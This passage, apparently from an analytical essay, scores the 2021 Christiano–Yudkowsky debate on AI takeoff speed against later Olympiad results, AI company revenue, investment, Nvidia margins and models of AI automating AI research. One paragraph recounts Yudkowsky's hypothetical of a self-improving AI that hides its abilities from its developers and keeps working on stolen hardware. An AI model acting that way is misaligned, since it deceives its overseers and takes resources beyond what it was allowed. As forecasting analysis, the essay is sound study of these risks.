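| Early 2022 | Manifold, soon after the market opened | 40% |
| March 2025 | Metaculus, 15 forecasters | Median of November 2025 for a gold by a publicly available language model |
| About May 2025 | Sceptical OpenAI researcher | Below one-third for OpenAI's model |
| July 2025 | Manifold, shortly before the contest | 45% |

Metaculus forecasters gave the same 8% as Christiano, though for a version of the challenge with an extra requirement. They were forecasting a date and weren't asked to assume anything about the shape of takeoff. So 8% was an ordinary estimate at the time and didn't depend on believing in continuous progress, which means the forecast's failure is at most weak evidence against that theory.

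In 2021, Wei's doctoral adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, had him forecast AI's progress in mathematics up to July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30% on MATH and thought everyone else was too optimistic. By that month, his own model had reached gold at the Olympiad, two steps further up his list of tests. Forecasters on the site Hypermind also underestimated progress on MATH. A trader commenting on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* noted that after one year, it was already far faster than they had predicted.

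Not everyone was surprised. One reader of Christiano's 2022 post gave a gold a 30% chance. Another thought that most people working in deep learning would agree with Yudkowsky and give it more than 16%. Christiano found this plausible, though he guessed that most academics in AI would side with him. He said the possibility that most practitioners agreed with Yudkowsky made him uneasy about the bet, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual opinion. If many practitioners with no special theory of takeoff would have given a gold 20% or 30%, Yudkowsky's success at 16% is weak evidence for the theory that sets him apart from them.

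Much of the surprise came before the 2025 contest. An event given an 8% chance carries 3.6 bits of surprise when it happens, while one given 45% carries about 1.2. Someone who started with Christiano's 8% forecast and agreed with the market's 45% just before the contest would therefore have experienced about two-thirds of the surprise beforehand, from the silver medal, better language models and other news. The market's estimate changed unevenly, but people following the subject had several warnings that a gold was possible, which is roughly what the continuous view predicts.

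In Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad*, the middle half of the forecast ran from June 2025 to August 2026. The question had only fifteen forecasters, too few to represent public opinion, but they already expected the event at about the right time.

### The $500 wager

In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, azsantosk (2023) announced another Olympiad bet, this one for money, with Michael Vassar. The terms resembled those of a Metaculus question that required an AI to win gold on the most recent Olympiad paper, except that the system didn't have to be open-source. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to judge any dispute. After the silver-medal result in 2024, azsantosk thought he was very likely to win, and the 2025 golds appear to have met the terms.

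azsantosk believed that once AI could beat people at mathematics, they would have no fundamental advantage left. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had recently said that people were still better than AI at reasoning. azsantosk also said in advance that if AI didn't come close to a gold, he would conclude that superintelligence was further away than he had thought, and that the main obstacle was probably finding better search methods, not building larger models.

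Several people who replied to *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* disagreed about what a gold would mean. One expected AI to master mathematics soon because software can check proofs, which lets a system learn from its own attempts. He didn't think this would indicate especially high general ability. Another argued that skills that seem to require general intelligence in people often turn out not to, as happened with Go. The general-purpose models of 2025 are some evidence against this, but not conclusive evidence, because DeepMind had trained its model further on mathematics.

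Christiano thought the gap was smaller. In the same discussion, he estimated that getting from an Olympiad gold to transformative research and development would probably take between a thousand and ten thousand times more computing, or equivalent improvements in algorithms, along with a comparable effort to collect suitable training data. If a gold had come in 2023, he would have expected transformative AI well before 2030. This forecast is also about dates, and a company could make that progress in many small steps or a few large ones.

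## Predictions about AI revenue, investment and chip profits

Christiano's argument for continuous takeoff depends on competition for profit, so predictions about money test it more directly than the Olympiad bet, which was about a skill that few companies were trying to sell. In September 2021, he and Yudkowsky discussed predictions about the income from coding assistants, the scale of investment in AI, and whether the chip company Nvidia could keep its very high profits. They never turned any of these into a scored bet, and most of the figures came from Christiano.

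### Income from coding assistants

In August 2021, OpenAI released Codex, a language model that writes computer code. Yudkowsky thought it had "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level, and he expected further jumps in its abilities. Christiano thought the first version was almost useless and that such models improved steadily as developers made them larger. He guessed that Codex's revenue would climb quickly to less than $10 million a year and then double every year.

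If income doubled every year from $10 million in 2021, it would reach $320 million in 2026. His starting figure was below $10 million, so his forecast for 2026 was below $320 million.

Codex can't settle the question because OpenAI withdrew the original model in 2023 and later gave its name to a different product. But other coding assistants have earned far more than Christiano expected. Anthropic announced that its assistant, Claude Code, had reached revenue of $1 billion a year in November 2025, six months after its public release. The company behind Cursor, a code editor built around AI, announced the same milestone that month. On Christiano's path, a product wouldn't reach that revenue until 2028.

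Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He thought he might be persuaded to bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's path, and he would have won that bet. Christiano wanted to bet on whether income would be above or below some figure. He thought he would be more surprised than Yudkowsky if the value of coding assistants made big jumps, but not if they failed to make money.

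Christiano's number was much too low, though he had offered it as a rough illustration. Income that grows tenfold every year can be as smooth as income that doubles, so the miss alone doesn't count against continuity. Winning the bet with "anything else" wouldn't have shown much foresight either, because that side covered almost every possible outcome.

### Whether the growth was smooth

Yudkowsky then suggested deciding the bet by the shape of Codex's income curve. Christiano would win if income followed a smooth exponential, Yudkowsky would win if it looked "jumpier", and neither would gain if Codex stagnated. Yudkowsky asked how they could quantify that, and they never settled on an answer.

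Anthropic's total revenue gives some idea of how the rule would work, although it includes much more than coding. Revenue is usually measured as a run rate, which projects revenue from a recent period over a whole year. *Anthropic Hits $3 Billion in Annualized Revenue as Enterprise AI Demand Surges* (Ahmad, 2025) put the run rate at about $3 billion in May 2025. The next two figures come from an Anthropic statement that appeared in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026). The July 2026 figure comes from one unnamed person, whom Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) described as familiar with the matter. The latest figure comes from Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

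| Date | Run rate | Origin of the figure | Average monthly growth since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | About $3 billion | Press report | – |
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | Company statement | 17% |
| April 2026 | Over $30 billion | Company statement | About 45% |
| End of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | One unnamed person | About 23% |
| 31 October 2026 | About $81 billion | Company filing | About 8% |

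A run rate is a projection, so none of these figures is the same thing as a year of audited revenue.

Revenue grew 27-fold in 17 months, or about tenfold a year. Steady growth at that rate would have given about $12 billion at the end of 2025, $22 billion in early April and $45 billion at the end of July. The reported figures are all within about 45% of that curve, so on a logarithmic chart they look like a straight line with a bulge.

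Yudkowsky's side could point out that the monthly growth rate nearly tripled in early 2026 and then fell to about a sixth of its peak. The latest rise was also uneven. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a surge within a single month and a warning in the filing that growth may slow sharply.

The result depends on how large a rise in revenue counts as a jump. Yudkowsky and Christiano never set that threshold, and anyone who sets it now can see who would win. If they had required revenue to triple within about three months, Yudkowsky would have won narrowly, since Anthropic's run rate went from $9 billion to over $30 billion in about that time. Christiano would have won if they had required a fivefold rise.

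Even an agreed threshold would test how fast income grows, which can differ a lot from how fast ability grows. Christiano recognised that the rule might be unfair to Yudkowsky, because many programmers would have to adopt a tool before it earned much, which would smooth out any sudden improvement. He also thought the size of each step would depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release a new version. A shortage of computing capacity could also smooth income growth by limiting how much a company can sell, however good its model is.

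Yudkowsky worried that competition would keep earnings well below the value that customers received. Prices have certainly fallen. TBPN Digest's *Daniel Gross's 2024 AGI predictions scored two years later* (2026) reported that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-4 fell 500-fold in two years, to $0.04 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while total spending kept rising. The source is a brief summary, so the exact multiple may not be reliable. But if prices are falling nearly that fast, revenue is a poor measure of how much work the models are doing.

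### Investment before the decisive systems

Christiano also expected that, in the years before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, a company like Google would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. He predicted that chip manufacturing would expand enormously and drive up the price of its inputs, and that investors would bid up AI companies until they could spend a significant fraction of world output on research and development.

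He estimated that in 2021 the world was spending roughly $10 billion a year on AI research and development and about $100 billion on computing hardware research. He expected the total to reach trillions of dollars, with most of it coming from people hoping for future profits, though he thought AI revenue would probably be in the trillions by then too.

Yudkowsky said this picture sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought investment would grow that fast only if AI could earn huge profits in some area where regulators couldn't stop it. He argued that most of the cost of aircraft and medical technology comes from regulation, and that building houses is largely illegal. He saw Bitcoin as an exception because it had escaped regulators for long enough to reach a trillion dollars. He could imagine AI doing something similar, such as talking hundreds of millions of people into giving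 away much of their income, but this wasn't his main expectation.

Christiano replied that AI could "pretty seamlessly" reach a few hundred billion dollars of revenue a year if companies just redirected their existing technology research budgets. He also saw plenty of room for growth in factories, robots, solar panels, mining equipment and data centres. Some countries might refuse to build these, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would.

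Events since then look more like Christiano's account. Anthropic, founded in the same year as the exchange, had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases by autumn 2026, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, or about $108 billion a year on average. Regulation hasn't kept investors from expecting enough profit to justify contracts this large.

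Yudkowsky thought an onlooker should start to lean towards Christiano's view if a single AGI project cost $50 billion. Anthropic's commitments are 18 times that, but they cover the whole company's computing over many years, including the machines that serve its customers. It is unclear how much any one model will cost.

Christiano specifically predicted spending on automating AI research, not on data centres in general, which can serve customers without contributing to research. Anthropic would have to devote about 22% of its commitments to research to reach $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean. Even then, much of that computing might go to ordinary experiments designed by people. So investment has reached the scale Christiano described, but it isn't clear that companies are spending it on automating research.

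Commitments can also overstate what a company ends up spending. Anthropic made these while it was growing extraordinarily fast, and the company warned in a filing that the growth may not last. Its revenue run rate would pass $1 trillion in late 2027 if it grew tenfold a year, but not until 2029 at the 8% a month it averaged from August to October 2026. Christiano's trillions of dollars in revenue are therefore still a forecast, and if a decisive system arrives this decade, the growth rate could affect whether Anthropic reaches $1 trillion first.

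Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if investment jumped from $100 billion of research and development in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. Money would then be arriving too fast for competitors to have explored the field beforehand. Anthropic's commitments total nearly $1 trillion, but they are spread over many years, so they don't count as such a jump.

### How much the revenue should count

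In 2023, Christiano tried to work out how much the growth of AI revenue should change an observer's beliefs about takeoff. He argued that, on the continuous view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, so revenue must first pass through every lower level. The discontinuous view implies that revenue will still be lower than that when takeoff happens, but it doesn't imply a specific figure.

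He therefore spread the discontinuous view's probability evenly over the six powers of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion. When revenue reached $1 billion, which he guessed would happen in 2023, two of the six had been ruled out. Revenue had a four-in-six chance of getting that far under the discontinuous view and was practically certain to under the continuous view, so the likelihood ratio was 6/4, or 1.5, in favour of continuity. At $100 billion, the ratio would be 3.

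Anthropic's $81 billion run rate alone brings the ratio to about 2.9, or 1.5 bits. Christiano said he would accept $100 trillion as the upper limit, which would reduce the ratio to about 2.3. Including other companies' revenue would raise both ratios slightly.

Another researcher in that discussion, who expected a fast takeoff, objected that Christiano was inventing a prediction for him. He thought language models were a different category of AI from the kind that would eventually take off, so his theory implied nothing about their sales, just as the law of conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium, and measuring that half-life gives no reason to doubt the law. He also thought it had been obvious for years that ordinary AI could earn at least $1 billion, because translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry.

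Christiano replied that a theory of fast takeoff has implications for this. If ordinary AI transforms the world before AGI exists, takeoff has been slow, so anyone who expects a fast takeoff must think the impact of ordinary AI will level off before that point. If they think it will level off between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, revenue so far is no evidence against them. But Christiano asked what principle would allow an impact of $1 trillion and rule out $10 trillion.

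Christiano seems right that the two views eventually differ about revenue, but his even spread probably exaggerates the difference below $100 billion. In 2021, Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised if AI were a pretty big deal in ten years without any AGI, and he thought a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions might exist by then. If his view gave revenue a 50% chance of reaching about $100 billion before the end, the likelihood ratio is 2, or one bit in Christiano's favour. At 80%, it would be about a third of a bit.

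In the 2021 exchange, Christiano said that low growth in AI would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because he himself was forecasting a fast rise to absurd levels, while Yudkowsky's model allowed AI to stay small. If slow growth would have counted against Christiano, fast growth has to count in his favour.

Observers still disagree about whether AI's economic effects favor Yudkowsky's view or Christiano's. After the Olympiad bet was settled, one participant in an online discussion said these effects were surprisingly small for systems so capable and easy to use, and called this a win for Yudkowsky. Another replied that AI companies' revenue was already about 0.4% of US output and growing very fast. He thought Christiano had expected more than $10 trillion of revenue before AI could easily take over the world. This commenter now considered that much revenue unlikely but expected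 more than $1 trillion, which would be closer to Christiano's figure than to Yudkowsky's on a logarithmic scale.

In the simple model of Christiano's world output test, takeoff counts as fast if AI output grows more than about threefold a year as the first one-year doubling of world output approaches. Anthropic has been growing at about three times that rate. A young company can grow much faster than a whole industry, and its growth should slow as it gets larger. But if the industry kept up anything like this pace, AI revenue would pass every level Christiano predicted, and takeoff would still be fast by his definition.

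### Nvidia's profits

Most AI developers have trained their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is the main company that designs them. In 2021, Christiano thought Google's AI chips, TPUs, were about as good as GPUs or slightly worse. He believed Nvidia could still sell GPUs for ten times what they cost to make because it was so far ahead of its other competitors.

Yudkowsky asked how Nvidia could keep such a markup, which he called "pretty un-Paul-ish", presumably because Christiano expected competition to reduce large leads. Christiano answered that Nvidia's lead had never been worth much, since the company hadn't sold many GPUs for purposes other than gaming. He predicted that the lead would shrink now that there was more money at stake. He expected that Nvidia's shares might do well in a general AI boom but would fall relative to other companies exposed to AI.

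He offered to measure this against TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. Yudkowsky warned that a comparison of two shares would be noisy and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could decide it. Christiano also didn't consider TSMC very exposed to AI. He mainly claimed that buyers would eventually move away from GPUs and Nvidia wouldn't be able to keep its markup. He had already lost a similar bet with his own savings when he moved money from Nvidia into other chip companies, which rose by 50% over the following year while Nvidia rose by 70%.

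He would have lost again, because Nvidia's share price rose roughly eightfold between September 2021 and the end of 2025, while TSMC's shares in New York rose about two and a half times. According to TBPN Digest, Nvidia's market value increased by roughly $3.2 trillion in two years.

The markup grew as well. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, rose from about 65% in the financial year that ended in January 2022 to about 75% three years later. This means its products went from selling for about 2.9 times their direct cost to about four times. A tenfold markup would require a margin of 90%. Christiano may have meant only Nvidia's data-centre chips, but the company's overall margin moved in the opposite direction from his forecast.

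He was partly right about the competition. In April 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of new TPU capacity. Asianet Newsable reported that Anthropic trains and runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Buyers have alternatives, but demand for AI chips has grown so much that Nvidia could gain strong competitors and still raise its margins.

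This was Christiano's clearest failure among the economic predictions, but it is very weak evidence about takeoff. Yudkowsky made no prediction to compare with Christiano's, and Christiano admitted that the prediction only set his view against the market's. An investor who expected AI to improve smoothly could have bought Nvidia shares for the same reasons as one who expected a jump. Yudkowsky mentioned that a colleague who broadly shared his views had also bought shares in AI companies.

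The forecast bears slightly on Christiano's argument from competition. Nvidia has kept a very profitable lead while its market grew into one of the most valuable in the world, which suggests that leads in AI could also last longer than he expects. But Nvidia was already ahead in 2021, so its success doesn't show that a company can gain a lead suddenly.

### A decisive system off to one side

Yudkowsky thought large investments in AI might come without proving Christiano right. At the end of their first chat, he wrote that a trillion dollars could go into what looked like AI research, and the system that ended the world could still be "a weird prototype off to one side of that". The Wright brothers built their aircraft while others spent far more on other ways to travel. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, many companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of about 15 people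 with a large company's computing power was trying to build a similar system.

He developed this the next day with an idea from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses "secrets" to mean valuable facts that people could find out but few know. On Yudkowsky's reading, Christiano's argument requires that no such secret exists about how to build AGI, so that nobody could spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thought this poorly described how people usually invent things. The world often fails to prepare even for a profitable need that is easy to foresee, as the lack of ready vaccine factories before Covid-19 showed.

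Christiano expected the decisive system to be a fairly ordinary example of a technology that was already earning trillions. He argued that if one system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month, and would have reached that power first. He accepted that individual projects often improve suddenly when someone finds a missing trick, but he didn't expect the leading projects to do so.

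Yudkowsky didn't rule out Christiano's version. He thought the first AGI might come from further work on an approach that had already made people rich, or even, somewhat less probably, from one that many people were then rushing to profit from. The Olympiad gold medals won by general language models fit that possibility, but one milestone can't show that the first AGI will also come from such models.

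Total revenue and investment are poor ways to detect the kind of project Yudkowsky has in mind. A $1 billion side project would be less than 1% of what Anthropic expects to spend on computing in an average year to 2030. To detect one, an observer would need to know how much each company was spending on each line of research, which companies have good commercial reasons to keep secret.

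## Predictions about AI doing AI research

Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about what happens when AI takes over the work of improving AI, and revenue and investment are indirect signs of this. Both expected it to eventually make progress enormously faster. Christiano expected the speed-up to build visibly over years, while Yudkowsky thought AI might go from mediocre to great at this work within a month.

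### The crossover point

Christiano argued that human researchers already improve AI at some rate, and that AI adds a little to their work, with its contribution growing until it equals theirs. AI will be about as fast as people when it overtakes them, he argued, so progress at that crossover point should be close to the pace people have already set. If AI systems have been taking about a year to become twice as useful, the next stage should take about a year too, not weeks. He imagined doubling times falling from twelve months to six and then three.

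He asked why AI would overtake its researchers only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds. He pointed out that human culture overtook biological evolution when the two were equally fast, not when culture had become infinitely fast.

In a simple model of this, human researchers contribute a fixed amount, 1, and AI contributes *a*, so the total pace of research is 1 + *a*. Human researchers working without AI would double *a* every year.

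| AI's contribution (*a*) | Pace compared with people alone | AI's share of the research | Time until *a* doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1.1 times | 11% | 10 months |
| 1/4 | 1.25 times | 20% | 9 months |
| 1/2 | 1.5 times | 33% | 7 months |
| 1 (crossover) | 2 times | 50% | 5 months |
| 2 | 3 times | 67% | 3 months |
| 4 | 5 times | 80% | 2 months |
| 8 | 9 times | 89% | 1 month |

In the equation, AI's contribution takes about 26 months to grow from an eighth of the human contribution to equal it, which is the crossover, and becomes infinite 12 months later. The equation must break down before then, but it shows why Christiano estimated roughly a year from crossover to takeoff. The last stages are extremely fast, but each follows from a slightly slower one.

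Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could locate such a point. He asked when exactly in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and what the vertical axis would be on a graph of AI progress. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls, or how quickly results improve at constant spending. Yudkowsky thought the first would be "a cool thing to measure", but not obviously relevant to anything important.

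He also asked whether research would count as twice as fast if AI sped up everything except the journal editors. Christiano said he meant the field's overall output, including any actual delays. If human gatekeepers always held progress back, AI would never double the pace and his prediction would be wrong. So faster researchers aren't enough to confirm it. If AI makes half of a researcher's work four times as fast and doesn't change the rest, the whole job gets done only 1.6 times as fast.

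### What happens at a factor of one

Yudkowsky responded to the staged speed-up with the analogy of a nuclear pile, in which neutron multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to completely different results. The same model can have such a threshold if AI does all the research and progress also gets harder.

Suppose each doubling of AI's ability doubles the research it can do per month. The next doubling then takes half as long as the last if it needs the same amount of research, and just as long if it needs twice as much. Let *k* be 2 divided by the factor by which the research needed grows from one doubling to the next, so that each doubling takes 1/*k* times as long as the one before. In every row of this table, the first doubling takes a year.

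| *k* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ability after ten years | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13.3 months | 14.8 months | About 140-fold | Doublings keep getting slower |
| 0.999 | 12.01 months | 12.02 months | About 990-fold | Doublings keep getting slower |
| 1.001 | 11.99 months | 11.98 months | About 1,060-fold | No limit, after about 1,000 years |
| 1.1 | 10.9 months | 9.9 months | About 40 million-fold | No limit, after 11 years |
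| 1.2 | 10 months | 8.3 months | Already past any limit | No limit, after 6 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | Already past any limit | No limit, after 2 years |

Yudkowsky is right that a smooth change in one number, *k*, can produce a sharp change in output. Progress slows forever if *k* is below 1, but if *k* is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Raising *k* from 0.9 to 1.1 multiplies the ability AI reaches in ten years by more than 250,000.

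But the values he chose give similar results here. After ten years, *k* = 1.001 leaves AI only about 6% ahead of where 0.999 would. The two values give very different results in a nuclear pile because a generation of neutrons lasts a fraction of a second, whereas ten thousand generations of AI systems would take 5,000 years if each lasted six months.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI research. It is the gain in research productivity from a small improvement in AI, times the fraction of that gain that survives testing and deployment, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next.

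In Burtsev's model, however much research a company does, the amplification rate can't exceed the natural logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the length of the cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement takes at least ten months to double. The reproduction number rises past 1 smoothly, and Burtsev notes that the change may at first be hard to distinguish from ordinary acceleration. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, because a company has many researchers and chips. If the remaining problems get hard enough, the number can fall back below 1 and end the period of amplification.

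An abrupt takeoff therefore needs a reproduction number far above 1, a cycle much shorter than a few months, or both. Yudkowsky's 2021 example had some of both. A company uses an AI to help build smaller AIs, then has the next version work on itself. That version rebuilds itself, the excited developers give it ten times the computing power, and the result is a deeply general system that hides its abilities and continues its research on stolen hardware. This could happen quickly if an AI can improve itself substantially without a new training run. If each large gain needs months of training, it is much harder to see how the sequence could fit into a week.

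In a 2022 exchange, Christiano said he expected *k* to pass 1 well before takeoff and nothing dramatic to happen at that point, because AI-driven progress would still be slow compared with what people were achieving. One could then forecast the speed of takeoff from the rate of progress under human researchers. He also gave a made-up 50% range, in which AI would be superhuman at 15–60% of tasks before it was superhuman at AI research. On this view, improving AI is one of many jobs that AI learns at about the same time.

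One of Yudkowsky's colleagues replied that his own view didn't rest on recursive self-improvement. He expected some threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans, and thought self-improvement would be easier to start in a cleanly designed mind than in a huge, opaque model. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a later restatement on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats rapid self-improvement as decently likely but unnecessary to the argument that superintelligence would kill everyone. It also says that nobody knows where the thresholds are. This makes the position harder to refute with data on AI research, because slow, visible automation of that research would count against the 2021 story about a system that improves itself overnight, but much less against an unknown threshold somewhere else.

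### Estimates of how long takeoff would last

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, quantifies a continuous version of this feedback. It measures takeoff as the time AI takes to go from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. A task counts once AI could "readily" automate it, meaning organisations would find the change profitable and could make it within a year if they prioritised it. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks. The starting point is well beyond a useful chatbot, since 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

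Davidson measured difficulty in effective compute, the amount of computing used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. He guessed that AI able to do all tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though he considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible.

He then estimated how long it would take to close that gap:

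- A rough calculation with human investment alone gives about eight years.
- A more careful treatment of the bottlenecks in that investment raises this to 12 years.
- Letting AI speed up research and economic growth along the way cuts it to five.
- Varying all the uncertain inputs together gives a median of about three.

So in his central scenario, AI's help more than halves the length of takeoff without causing a jump. After using his own judgment to adjust the results for factors the model leaves out, he gave these probabilities, with a separate column for the automation of research on AI software and hardware.

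| Chance that takeoff is shorter | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI software and hardware research |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 0.8 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 10 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 20 years | 25 years |

Davidson expected AI research to be easier to automate than the average job, so the times in the research column are longer because they start from an earlier point. He also expected less than a year to pass between AI that matches human professionals at every cognitive task and AI that far surpasses them.

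The model assumes that AI improves continuously as research effort increases, so its figures can't show that takeoff will be continuous. But they are an example of how someone can reject jumps altogether and still think a takeoff of under a year is a serious possibility.

Later work from Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson now works, concentrates on software. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that if AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate progress. Their conclusion depends on this automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that historical estimates, including Eth and Davidson's, suggest that better algorithms alone don't make the next ones easy enough to find for progress to keep accelerating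 on its own.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, changed several of its estimates in 2026. It relies on the time horizon, the testing organisation METR's measure of the longest task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo now thinks the time horizon is doubling every four months, down from his earlier estimate of 5.5, while his colleague Eli Lifland estimates 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thinks AI needs to take over a company's coding, from three years at 80% reliability to one year. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. But these revisions extend a smooth trend to estimate when automation will arrive, so they provide little evidence about whether it will arrive with a jump.

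### AI's part in AI research in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these percentages. The company also reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of AI development.

Those two findings are more compatible than they seem. In the crossover model, when AI does 26% of the research, the total pace is only about 1.35 times the human pace. Davidson similarly guessed that AI research would go about 1.3 times as fast once AI had automated 20% of its cognitive tasks, and 1.8 times as fast at 40%. Neither side of the dispute should have expected the pace to have doubled already.

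The speed of the rise is harder to reconcile with Christiano's view. In the crossover model, AI's share of research doubles every year, so it would take almost five years to rise from 1% to 26%. At Anthropic, the share of work that Claude leads rose that much in six months. AI may be passing through the human range much faster than Christiano's view suggests. However, the share of work that Claude leads can rise sharply even if its abilities improve smoothly. A model that is slightly too unreliable to lead one kind of project is probably too unreliable to lead hundreds of similar ones, and a small improvement lets it lead them all. Claude must also have contributed to a lot of work in February without leading it, so its share of the progress probably rose by less.

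OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It based this on its own measurements. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

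Anthropic's 26% figure may not mean that AI can readily automate a fifth of all AI research, which is the starting point for Davidson's forecast. The figure comes from a single company, and leading a project under supervision isn't the same as automating it. If AI did reach that starting point in mid-2026, Davidson's estimates would give about a 20% chance of full automation by mid-2028.

Cunningham and colleagues collected other evidence of how much AI helps. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The official report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave a self-reported gain of about four times. Anthropic's engineers added roughly eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures are hard to compare,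 but they all point to much wider use.

The gains are also uneven. AI models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which by one estimate used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Engineers who write code several times as fast may therefore spend more of their time waiting for results.

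Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up even when the number of researchers, the supply of chips and all other outside inputs stay fixed. Fully automating research doesn't guarantee this, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

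Their condition is that the product of three numbers must exceed 1:

- **The return to research.** They put this at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency (the ability a developer gets from a given amount of computing) and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year.
- **The effect of better algorithms on AI ability.** They use about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.
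- **The effect of AI ability on research.** This is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the index, and it is the hardest of the three to measure.

For the product to reach 1, the last number must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. A rough calculation from engineers' reports puts it at about 9% since coding agents appeared, which makes the product about 0.6. Each improvement then leads to another about 0.6 times as large, and the whole series adds up to about two and a half times the original. This boost is substantial, but it dies away without new people and chips. The paper finds ample evidence that the 9% has been rising, and it doesn't rule out crossing the 15% threshold in the near future.

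The result is sensitive to uncertain inputs. One estimate the paper cites has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that figure gives a return to research of about 2.1 and lowers the requirement to about 7%, so the feedback would already be self-sustaining. If research effort has grown faster than the paper assumes, as OpenAI's rapid shift of computing to coding agents suggests, the requirement rises again. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running AI for research, so the threshold is uncertain by at least a factor of two.

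The technology writer Ramez Naam objected in September 2026 to talk of an intelligence explosion. On his reading, OpenAI's models had made no progress on a test of the company's real research tasks, whatever their gains elsewhere. Progress on such tasks matters because a company can generate far more code without making many more discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar possibility, a "growth spurt" in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part becomes the bottleneck. If a training method has two steps that use equal resources and AI nearly eliminates what one of them uses, the whole method becomes only about twice as efficient. Naam's objection is good evidence against a runaway process in 2026, but weaker evidence about what comes next, because neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky expects research to speed up much while people still do most of it.

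*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that more AI participation in research doesn't by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement, which requires the gains from one cycle to increase the capacity for gains in the next.

So far, events fit Christiano's forecast better. He said AI would gradually automate AI research before the end of the world, and in 2026 it is doing part of that research at two leading companies, under human direction. In 2021, Yudkowsky said that AI doing all AI research sounded like something that happens after the end, "hence doesn't happen", though he didn't want to sound too definite before he understood what the phrase meant. Partial automation doesn't test that remark, which was about AI doing all the research, and his own example also began with an AI helping to build smaller AIs.

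However, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be very surprised by a powerful prototype that nobody had used to automate large parts of AI research, either because earlier versions weren't useful for it or because big companies hadn't adopted them. Both explanations now look much less likely, because companies adopted AI for research quickly, before it was very good at the work. That favours Christiano, but only modestly, since Yudkowsky said such a prototype was possible without giving it a probability.

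### What could separate the two views

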